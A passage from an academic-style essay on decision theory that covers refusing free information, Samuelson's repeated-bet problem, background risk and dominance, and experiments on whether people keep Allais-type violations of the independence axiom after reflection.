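Better information makes more plans possible and removes none. Suppose one weather forecast is right 80 per cent of the time and another is right 90 per cent of the time. Someone who follows the first can carry an umbrella on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry days. Someone who follows the second can match those rates by carrying an umbrella with probability 7/8 when it predicts rain and 1/8 when it does not. They can also carry one on 90 per cent of rainy days and only 10 per cent of dry days, which is impossible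 with the first forecast. Adding plans to a set cannot make the best one worse. This argument requires only a stable ranking of plans, which the investor has, and not the independence axiom.

However, the resolute investor gains nothing from looking at the coin, because it would have made the same choice without looking. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore call this defence of free information "somewhat trivial". In their example about accuracy, the best plan under the p² rule is to keep a credence of 0.65 whatever the test shows. Someone who followed that plan could look at the evidence but would have to ignore it, which seems no better than avoiding it.

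A resolute hospital, which applies its limit to the whole plan, can use the perfect forecast to order 10 doses in a normal week and none before a surge. Its chance of running short is still 4 per cent, and its mean cost falls to $960. This gain is disturbing, because the hospital uses its knowledge of the surge only to save money on patients it had already planned to fail, and it would do better to give up the rule.

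### A defect or a cost?

Wakker took aversion to free information as evidence that violations of independence are irrational, and Neth reports that Buchak considers it a serious drawback of her own theory. But expected-utility maximisers can also have reason to refuse free information, even though accepting it sounds like common sense.

Ye describes a version of a puzzle about an unmarked clock with one hand and four possible positions. A glance rules out only the position opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, the remaining positions are 4, 1 and 2, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. If the hand is at an even number, the observer becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. Suppose a bet on odd or even gains $0.40 or loses $0.60. Anyone who glances and then maximises expected utility will always take the losing bet, so they should refuse to look. The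 example assumes that the observer cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance provided, which some philosophers deny is possible.

Neth's argument needs a weaker assumption. Good's proof requires agents to be certain that they will update their beliefs correctly, and few people should be certain of this. Those who are not may do better to refuse free information, for example by walking away from a persuasive stranger at the racetrack, even if they maximise expected utility.

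These examples show that refusing free information is not always a sign of a bad decision rule. But they do not excuse the investor, who can see the coin clearly and will draw the right conclusion from it. The investor refuses because it distrusts its later preferences.

Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing Good's principle with a weaker one, which they call Conditionality: rational agents will make their actions depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so for free. For example, the investor could program a computer to choose A or B according to how the coin lands. The investor loses nothing by this, because it can tell the computer to choose B on heads. Looking at the coin, by contrast, may change which instruction the investor wants to follow. Ye objects that Conditionality is too weak to recommend looking even to an expected-utility maximiser, since someone who chooses immediately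 already makes their action depend on the answer to a trivial question.

The comparison with the computer shows that the investor is avoiding the chance to choose again after seeing the coin, since it would not mind watching if it had already committed itself to B. Siniscalchi similarly suggests that agents may forgo free information because refusing it also limits what they can do later. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, studies a different aversion, in which people prefer to learn the result of a gamble all at once. Such people can dislike partial news even when they have no further choices to make.

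Wakker's argument therefore adds little to the money pump. Both assume an agent that expects to abandon its plan, and neither works if the agent can keep to it. Ahmed and Salow also doubt that the value of free evidence is a neutral basis for defending independence. Evidence that does not settle a question can move someone further from the truth, and the two sides disagree partly about whether that risk is worth taking. The investor's refusal to look is a drawback of combining its limit with sophisticated choice, whereas the hospital's refusal reveals a defect in its rule, because the rule violates dominance.

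An agent's refusal of free information can also affect other people. Suppose a fund manager must keep the chance of debt below 5 per cent and holds a portfolio with a mean of $100,000 and a 4 per cent chance of debt. A free audit would reveal, with equal probability, that the chance is zero or 8 per cent, without changing the mean. If it were 8 per cent, the manager would have to switch to a safe portfolio worth $90,000. The audit would therefore lower mean wealth to $95,000, which gives the manager a reason to decline it, though the fund's clients might willingly give up $5,000 to remove the risk. A board that sets such a limit also has to decide which audits the manager must accept.

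## Should the rule apply to one choice or to a lifetime?

A board that limits a fund manager to a 5 per cent chance of ruin must also say whether the limit applies to each investment or to all of them together. If it applies to each, the manager may make twenty independent investments in a row, each with a 4 per cent chance of ruining the fund. The fund survives all twenty with probability 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44, so the total chance of ruin is about 56 per cent, although no single investment breaks the rule.

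If the 5 per cent limit covers the whole series, each of twenty equally risky investments can have only about a 0.26 per cent chance of ruin. The manager can't judge one investment without knowing about all the others. A single investment with a 4 per cent risk leaves about one percentage point for everything else, including risks nobody chose, such as fraud by an employee. If the unchosen risks already come to 5 per cent, the limit rules out any investment that adds to them at all, whatever its return.

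Applying the limit to all the choices together makes it stricter here because a later success can't make up for ruin. Where only the final total matters, gains can offset losses, so a limit may allow a series of gambles even though it would forbid each one on its own.

### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. They would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 otherwise. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. He thought the law of large numbers would make him virtually sure to come out ahead.

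| Number of bets | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Chance of losing money | Value under the p² rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | 50% | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | $212 | 25% | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | $260 | 12.5% | $9.38 |
| 18 | $900 | $636 | 4.8% | $543 |
| 19 | $950 | $654 | 8.4% | $584 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.04% | $4,155 |

An agent that accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of losing money refuses one bet but takes a series of eighteen. It refuses a series of nineteen, because breaking even then requires seven wins instead of six.

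An agent with the p² rule, and utility equal to money, accepts any series of three or more of these bets. The agent values a lottery at the mean of the lower of two independent draws, which for a long series is roughly the mean minus 0.56 standard deviations. The mean grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the deduction for risk falls from $75 for a single bet to about $8 per bet for a hundred.

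The colleague was right about his chance of winning, but the law of large numbers applies to the average result per bet. The total becomes less predictable as the series gets longer, and the largest possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth the series could produce must also refuse the series. The agent would do better to skip the last bet whatever happened in the first 99, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

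An agent with constant absolute risk aversion meets the condition if it refuses the bet once, because it makes the same choices at every level of wealth. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), it would pay about $36 to avoid one bet and about $3,550 to avoid a hundred. Some rules that violate independence also give the same answer whether they are applied to each gamble separately or to all of them together. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) examines rules that respect dominance and value a combination of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values. For bounded gambles, these rules are the entropic measures and averages of them with different degrees of risk aversion. Such averages are generally not linear in the probabilities.

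Most familiar utility functions do not meet Samuelson's condition. For example, an agent with a square-root utility function refuses his bet only if its total wealth is below $112.50. As in Rabin's theorem, refusing a modest bet over a wide range of wealth requires a utility function that flattens very quickly. Samuelson acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might reasonably accept a long series of bets if it would accept single bets at higher levels of wealth and the losses at lower levels are not too painful.

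Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, gives an example of this. A donor can pay for surgery that cures one person of blindness for certain, or fund lobbying that has a 1 per cent chance of curing 101 people. If the donor's utility is the square root of the number cured, surgery is better for up to 2,540 repetitions of the choice, and lobbying is better after that. Wilkinson also states a general theorem, which is too broad, that an agent whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth will always prefer the option with the higher mean after enough repetitions. A counterexample is an agent whose utility function is the sum of two exponential utility functions, with constants of 0.01 and 0.02. Its risk aversion falls with wealth but never below 0.01. It refuses the colleague's bet at every level of wealth, so by Samuelson's theorem it refuses every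 series.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Together, these have the same mean as the original bet, but a standard deviation of only $15 and a maximum loss of $100. The agent that would pay $36 to avoid the original bet values this series at about $49. Insurance companies similarly become safer by dividing their risks among more owners, whereas insuring twice as many ships with the same owners doubles the most they can lose.

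### Seeing one's choices as a series

The p² rule rejects one bet and accepts a hundred, so it seems to explain the colleague's preferences. But Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that this pattern is a problem for Buchak's theory. Few people are offered a hundred bets at once, but everyone takes many small risks over a lifetime, such as catching an unreliable train or trying a restaurant where the food varies.

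Suppose the colleague follows the p² rule and can take his bet once a day for a hundred days, learning the results only at the end. If he is resolute, he accepts every bet, a plan he values at $4,155. If he is sophisticated, he expects to refuse on the last day, when only one bet remains. That makes the day before the last day on which he might accept, so he expects to refuse then too, and the same reasoning leads him to refuse every day. He would pay up to $4,155 at the start for a device that forced him to accept every bet.

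Critics of expected utility theory often recommend resolute choice, partly to avoid paying for such devices. Many decision theorists also hold that people may simplify a decision only if they would reach the same conclusion after considering everything relevant. For a resolute agent with the p² rule, that includes all the other risks in its life. It might avoid the unreliable train if it considers two journeys together, but take it if it considers three journeys, or two journeys and a risky lunch. Once it considers a lifetime of small gambles, it treats each one almost as an expected-utility maximiser would. Thoma concludes that the colleague can justify refusing the single bet only by ignoring the rest of his life.

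A defender of Buchak's theory could let agents choose how far ahead to look, or let them be less than fully resolute. Thoma replies that the same risk function would then be compatible with almost any pattern of choices. It would give little guidance and would no longer describe a stable trait such as prudence, which is what Buchak takes it to describe.

Wilkinson answers that risk-averse agents still choose differently from risk-neutral ones in several kinds of cases. If two options have the same mean, a risk-averse agent prefers the safer one however often the choice recurs. Some agents are also so cautious that they will not face enough choices for the difference to disappear. In the two-charities example, a donor using the p² rule would have to face the choice about 320,000 times before lobbying became the better plan. Wilkinson suggests that people who want to be mildly cautious in everyday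 choices can adopt a more extreme risk function.

That suggestion requires extreme risk aversion. If an agent's risk function has the form pˣ, it needs an exponent above 1,000 to refuse the colleague's hundred bets as a series. The agent would then value a 99 per cent chance of $1 million at less than $50. Rabin found a similar problem for concave utility.

Wilkinson's better reply concerns decisions with much larger stakes than anything else the agent will face, such as a political leader's decision to start a war. Thousands of small gambles do little to dilute a risk of that size. A sophisticated agent may also become more cautious near the end of its life, when few other risks remain. Thoma's argument is mainly about small stakes, and it succeeds there, because a resolute agent with a moderate risk function has no good reason to refuse bets like the colleague's. Risk-averse theories would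 therefore still differ from expected utility theory, but only in rare and important decisions.

### Risks in the background

Other risks matter even to an agent that isn't planning a long series of gambles, because its job, its health and the value of its house already make its wealth uncertain. If W is this uncertain wealth and X is a bet, the agent is choosing between W and W + X. The sum W + X may stochastically dominate W even when X does not stochastically dominate a certain $0.

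*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* proves that whenever one gamble has a higher mean than another, adding some independent background risk to both makes the first dominate the second. For a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, it is enough to add a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 that follows a normal distribution 99 per cent of the time and has heavier tails otherwise. With that background risk, every agent that respects dominance must accept the bet, whatever its attitude to risk. For any finite list of gambles with different means, a single background risk can make such an agent rank them all by their means.

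The background risk in that theorem is constructed for the gambles. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) found a condition for dominance that covers many ordinary distributions of background risk. They measure the riskiness of a bet X by the number R for which the average of e^(−X/R) is 1. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion of 1/R is indifferent to the bet, so a higher R means fewer agents with constant absolute risk aversion would accept it. For a coin toss that wins $11 or loses $10, R is about $110. They measure the size of the background risk W by how slowly its lower tail thins out. If the mean of X is positive and R is no greater than this size, W + X dominates W.

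The Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and tails that fall exponentially, shows why this works. If its scale is λ dollars, losing $10 multiplies the chance of ending below any given low level by e^(10/λ), and winning $11 multiplies it by e^(−11/λ). The average of these two factors is at most 1 once λ reaches about 110 (a standard deviation of $156). If λ is 200, taking the bet lowers the chance of ending below any low level by about 0.1 per cent. An agent that limits this chance should therefore accept the bet even if it is already at that limit.

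The colleague's bet has a riskiness of about $208, so a Laplace background with a standard deviation of $294 makes accepting it dominant. Someone with $100,000 in an index fund faces more uncertainty than that, with a daily standard deviation of about $1,000 according to Mu and colleagues. They cite a survey of an American bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, in which 71 per cent turned down a hypothetical coin toss to win $550 or lose $500. If wealthy people who refuse such bets respect dominance, they are probably judging the bet in isolation, which economists call narrow framing.

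These results require a background risk that is independent of the bet and has a heavy enough lower tail. If the background risk has a worst possible outcome, the $10 loss makes that outcome worse, so W + X cannot dominate W. A normal distribution has no worst outcome, but its tails are too thin. A normal background risk does work if something such as bankruptcy law sets a minimum on the agent's wealth. With mean wealth of $100,000 and a minimum of zero, a standard deviation of about $3,320 is enough for the $11 bet.

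Agents with constant absolute risk aversion are not a counterexample, although independent background risk doesn't change their choices as long as their expected utility is finite. When the background risk has tails heavy enough to make a bet dominant that they would otherwise refuse, their expected utility is minus infinity whether or not they take the bet, so it cannot rank the two options.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) uses a similar result to propose a general theory of choice in which agents only have to avoid dominated options. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible is very uncertain how much good there will be in the world regardless of their choice. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty often makes the option with the higher mean dominant. In Wilkinson's example, lobbying dominates surgery if the number of people who will be cured anyway has a Laplace distribution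 with a standard deviation of about 7,100. But if lobbying had a one-in-a-billion chance of helping 1.01 billion people, the standard deviation would have to be about 70 billion. The theory can therefore require agents to take many ordinary gambles without requiring them to pursue every tiny chance of an enormous prize.

Applying the rule to a lifetime makes the right choice depend on matters that seem irrelevant to it. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, raise this objection against rules that refuse very unlikely prizes, however large. Under such rules, the best act can depend on events in remote regions of space and time that the agent cannot influence. A lifetime limit on ruin has a milder form of the same problem, since a person's risk of serious illness can determine whether they may make an unrelated investment.

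### Large, linked and irreversible risks

Multiplying a bet's stakes by 1,000 multiplies its riskiness by 1,000. For the colleague to regard a coin toss that wins $200,000 or loses $100,000 as dominant, his background wealth would need a standard deviation of about $294,000. If the standard deviation is $1,500, an agent with the p² rule values the original bet at about $46, compared with −$25 without background risk, but still values the larger one at about −$25,000. Background risk therefore gives an agent little reason to be risk-neutral about a gamble that could lose it most of its wealth.

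Repetition also does not help when the gambles succeed or fail together. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a small chance of saving a thousand. If success depends each time on the same unknown digits of pi, repeating the gamble saves either a thousand people every time or nobody at all. Similarly, if there is a 5 per cent chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth and a thousand people work on deflecting it, there is still a 95 per cent chance that all their work is unnecessary. Carlsmith thinks that expected utility theory gives the right advice in such cases, but that the long-run argument cannot explain why.

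Correlation can also reverse the effect of background risk. Suppose the $11 bet loses whenever the agent's other wealth falls below its median. With a Laplace background and λ = 200, taking the bet raises the chance of ending below any low level by about 5 per cent. An agent at its limit must refuse this bet, although it should accept an independent bet with the same payoffs.

When ruin is irreversible, what happens during the series matters as well as the final result. Someone who starts with $500, and must stop if the money runs out, has about a 9 per cent chance of going broke during a long series of the colleague's bets. If they could borrow freely and finish all hundred, they would have a 0.04 per cent chance of losing money overall.

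The fund manager's investments are more dangerous because the stakes grow with the fund. Suppose each investment increases the fund by 10 per cent if it succeeds and has a 4 per cent chance of wiping it out. After a hundred investments, the fund's mean value is about 230 times its starting value, but there is only a 1.7 per cent chance that anything is left. A limit on the risk of each investment allows the manager to continue indefinitely, so a board that wants the fund to survive has to limit the risk of the whole series.

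## Do people keep these preferences when they reflect?

Many arguments about independence end in disagreement over which preferences seem reasonable on reflection. When Maurice Allais presented his choice problems to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1952, Savage answered as most people do and so violated his own theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examine how he then convinced himself he had made an error. Allais thought a rational person could reflect just as carefully and keep the original choices.

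Experiments can show which reaction is more common. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, adopt a test that the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010. Experimenters show people the independence axiom and what it implies about their choices, then see whether they change those choices. If they do, this supports the view that they accept the axiom and violated it by mistake. If they don't, the axiom's defenders can't rely as heavily on its intuitive appeal.

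Whether people keep their choices when they reflect does not settle what is rational. They may keep them because they have not understood the axiom, or change them because they defer to whoever explained it. And if a standard of rationality had to match whatever people endorse, nobody could use it to criticise what they endorse.

### Reading the other side's argument

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices. People who had violated the independence axiom then read an argument for respecting it, people who had respected it read Allais's defence of violating it, and everyone chose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common response. But the choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small for much statistical analysis.

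A more recent experiment repeated the test with 147 people, who knew that one of their choices would determine their pay. At first, 60 of them violated independence. These 60 then read an argument for the axiom, and 32 of them stopped violating it. The other 87 read Allais's argument against it, and 33 of them began to violate it. Although 65 people switched, the number of violators only rose from 60 to 61.

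The argument for independence therefore persuaded a larger share of its readers. However, half of the people it persuaded had made the reverse of the Allais choices, a pattern that has no well-known defence. The two kinds of violation were about equally common at first, but 50 of the 61 people who violated independence at the end made the Allais choices.

Herweg and colleagues think this confirms Slovic and Tversky's result, but the design favoured Allais. Participants read no argument for the reverse pattern, so the arguments they did read were likely to make that pattern rarer whatever they thought of independence. Enough people also switched in each direction to suggest that many had no settled view.

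The absence of the Allais pattern from the first round is not unusual. In 2022 Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments and concluded that the pattern is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and it reverses at some probabilities. This weakens the claim that most people have the Allais preferences, but it does not show that people follow the independence axiom. In the experiment with 147 people, two in five violated the axiom before reading anything.

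### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before giving them any lotteries. Their 110 laboratory participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six axioms as rules about coloured circles, each standing for an unknown lottery. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the rule determine a choice or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom to check that people were not accepting every rule. Under the opposite of independence, someone who prefers A to B chooses a mixture containing B over the same mixture with A in place of B.

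Independence was selected by 83 per cent of the participants and its opposite by 14 per cent. Yet three quarters of those who selected independence then violated it at least once when choosing between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version with 500 people, which concentrated on independence.

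| Rule and setting | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Across all six axioms in the laboratory, when people's choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, they changed the choices in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in only 13 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes. The evidence about independence is weaker. Online, people who had selected independence changed their choices to fit it no more often than people who had selected the opposite rule changed theirs to fit that rule. Some people may have followed a rule because they had already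 selected it.

More reflective people were also no more likely to favour independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave the online participants a test on which people do better if they check their first answer. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of cases and dropped it in 17 per cent. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent.

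The conflicts that people left unresolved are hard to interpret. In the laboratory, 90 per cent of participants selected stochastic dominance, more than any other axiom, but they left 49 per cent of their conflicts with it unresolved. Few would infer that they reject dominance. They may not have understood the conflict or may have been tired. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at the last.

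Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one axiom at a time, allowing for each person having given several answers. They compared how often people corrected violations of each axiom with how often they corrected violations of its opposite. They found a reliable difference only for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a third option should not change someone's choice between the first two. They found no reliable difference for the independence axiom.

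Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 people, but it tested only the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who had selected that axiom corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for people who had selected its opposite. This supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's general idea but adds no evidence about the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

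Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who keep violating independence are rejecting it, but also that the axiom may be too complex for them to notice when they have broken it. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because people who haven't understood the axiom have not yet taken a position that its defenders must answer.

### Violations that people stand by

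Herweg and colleagues suspected that an axiom looks better than it should when people see it alongside its absurd opposite, so they left the opposites out. They let all 237 participants revise their answers, including those who had not initially endorsed an axiom. They also showed participants all their choices relevant to an axiom together, so that participants could treat repeated violations as a reason against it.

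One of their four axioms was branch independence, the part of independence that the Allais choices violate. Under this axiom, changing an outcome that two lotteries share should not change which lottery a person prefers. Forty per cent of participants violated it at least once, and only 40 per cent wanted it applied to their choices, compared with 82 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory.

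Herweg and colleagues classed a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person later changed their choices to fit the axiom and endorsed it, and as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and did not endorse it. Across the four axioms, about a quarter of the cases fell into one of these two groups, and 70 per cent of those were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except stochastic dominance, where the two were about equally common.

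This is stronger evidence of deliberate violation than the conflicts Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left alone, because these people also declined to endorse the axiom. But it may not be evidence for the rules that risk-averse agents follow. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that give people a reason to violate the axioms in order to avoid regret. In one pair, the payoffs depend on which of four events occurs:

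| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first has a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so the first dominates. Someone might still choose the second because the first pays nothing in the last column, where they would regret having turned down €30. An agent that follows the p² rule or limits its chance of ruin has no such reason, because it considers only each lottery's probabilities and payoffs. Some people who deliberately violated axioms in this experiment may have cared about regret rather than the shape of the distribution.

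Other evidence favours expected utility. Herweg and colleagues report that people who revisit earlier choices, without any lesson about axioms, tend to become more consistent with it. They also describe a 2021 study by Benjamin and colleagues, who showed people the same choice as a single-stage lottery and as a lottery with several stages. People who had answered the two versions differently tended to revise their answers towards what independence requires when they saw the versions together. The effect of reflection therefore seems to depend on how researchers prompt it. People tend to move towards independence when they reconsider a choice or see it in two forms, but a good argument for the Allais choices or a reminder of possible regret can move them away from it.

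### What people do with their plans

Researchers cannot sort people into naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers just by checking whether they carry out their plans. As Lotito explains, both resolute and sophisticated choosers carry out their plans, because a sophisticated chooser never adopts a plan they expect to abandon.

In 1998 Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested which principle of dynamic choice people break when they violate independence. They gave different groups different versions of the same problem, and found that people broke the principle that they should make the same choice before a chance event as they would make after it. Because the researchers compared groups, they could not say how any one person would respond to a conflict between their choices and this principle.

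In 2009, John Hey and Gianna Lotito tried to classify people as naive, resolute or sophisticated by recording both their choices in decision trees and how much they valued the chance to play them. Naive and resolute people value a tree by its best plan, but only resolute people carry that plan out. Sophisticated people make the same final choice as naive people but value the tree less because they foresee that choice. Hey and Lotito found that most people were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and that very few were sophisticated. Two years later, Hey and Luca Panaccione used a different task, in which people allocated money in stages, and classified most people as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and few as naive. These results differ too much for us to infer from either study how common each type is in general.

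In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) tested 157 people in Rotterdam for a similar conflict, using unknown probabilities. They used 200 numbered cards: 66 were red, and the rest were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Odd and even cards had the same mix of colours. People could win €10 by betting on a card's colour, and could choose one colour in case its number was odd and another in case it was even.

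Betting on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the proportions of blue and yellow. That is slightly better than betting on red both times, which wins on 66. But once people learn that the card is odd, a bet on blue has an unknown chance of winning, so anyone who dislikes unknown probabilities has a reason to switch to red. Switching departs from the original plan but treats the choice as a new problem, as separability requires.

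About a third of the participants were averse to unknown probabilities, and most of them switched. They departed from their plans about twice as often as they violated separability. In this respect they resemble the investor that applies its limit afresh after the coin toss, not Machina's investor.

That is a problem for the claim that people with such preferences already escape money pumps by keeping to their plans, but less of a problem for the claim that they should keep to them. The experiment is also limited as evidence about risk-averse rules, because aversion to unknown probabilities is different from caution about known ones, and someone may respond differently to each. Bleichrodt and colleagues did not offer people a chance to pay for a commitment, so a switch to red does not show whether someone was naive or had foreseen the change.

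### Looking for a threshold

The experiments on independence do not show whether people care about falling below a particular level. Researchers often assume that people have an aspiration level at zero, so that any gain counts as success and any loss as failure. In that case utility jumps at zero, and turning a small loss into a small gain should affect people's choices much more than a change of the same size that does not cross zero.

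Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, used this jump to test the assumption in two experiments. They varied the number of outcomes and used both round and non-round probabilities, in case people rely on a threshold only when a lottery is complicated. They found no support for an aspiration level at zero in either simple or complex lotteries. Overall, choices were consistent with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses differently and weight probabilities unevenly.

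Other researchers have found that people do care about the overall chance of success. In 2005 John Payne let people improve gambles that had several possible gains and losses, and they often added money where it would raise the overall chance of winning something. The two findings may be compatible. Diecidue and colleagues note that their results could also arise if people have different aspiration levels. If one person wants to avoid any loss and another wants to win at least €10, their combined choices need not show a jump at zero.

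Even a clear jump would not show that people follow a fixed limit on the chance of ruin, because a fixed penalty could also produce it. To detect a limit, researchers would have to keep raising the mean payoff of a lottery whose chance of failure is slightly above that limit and see whether people still refuse it. Losing a few euros in a laboratory is also very different from losing a farm or a company, so people might have a firm limit for ruin that they never apply in an experiment.
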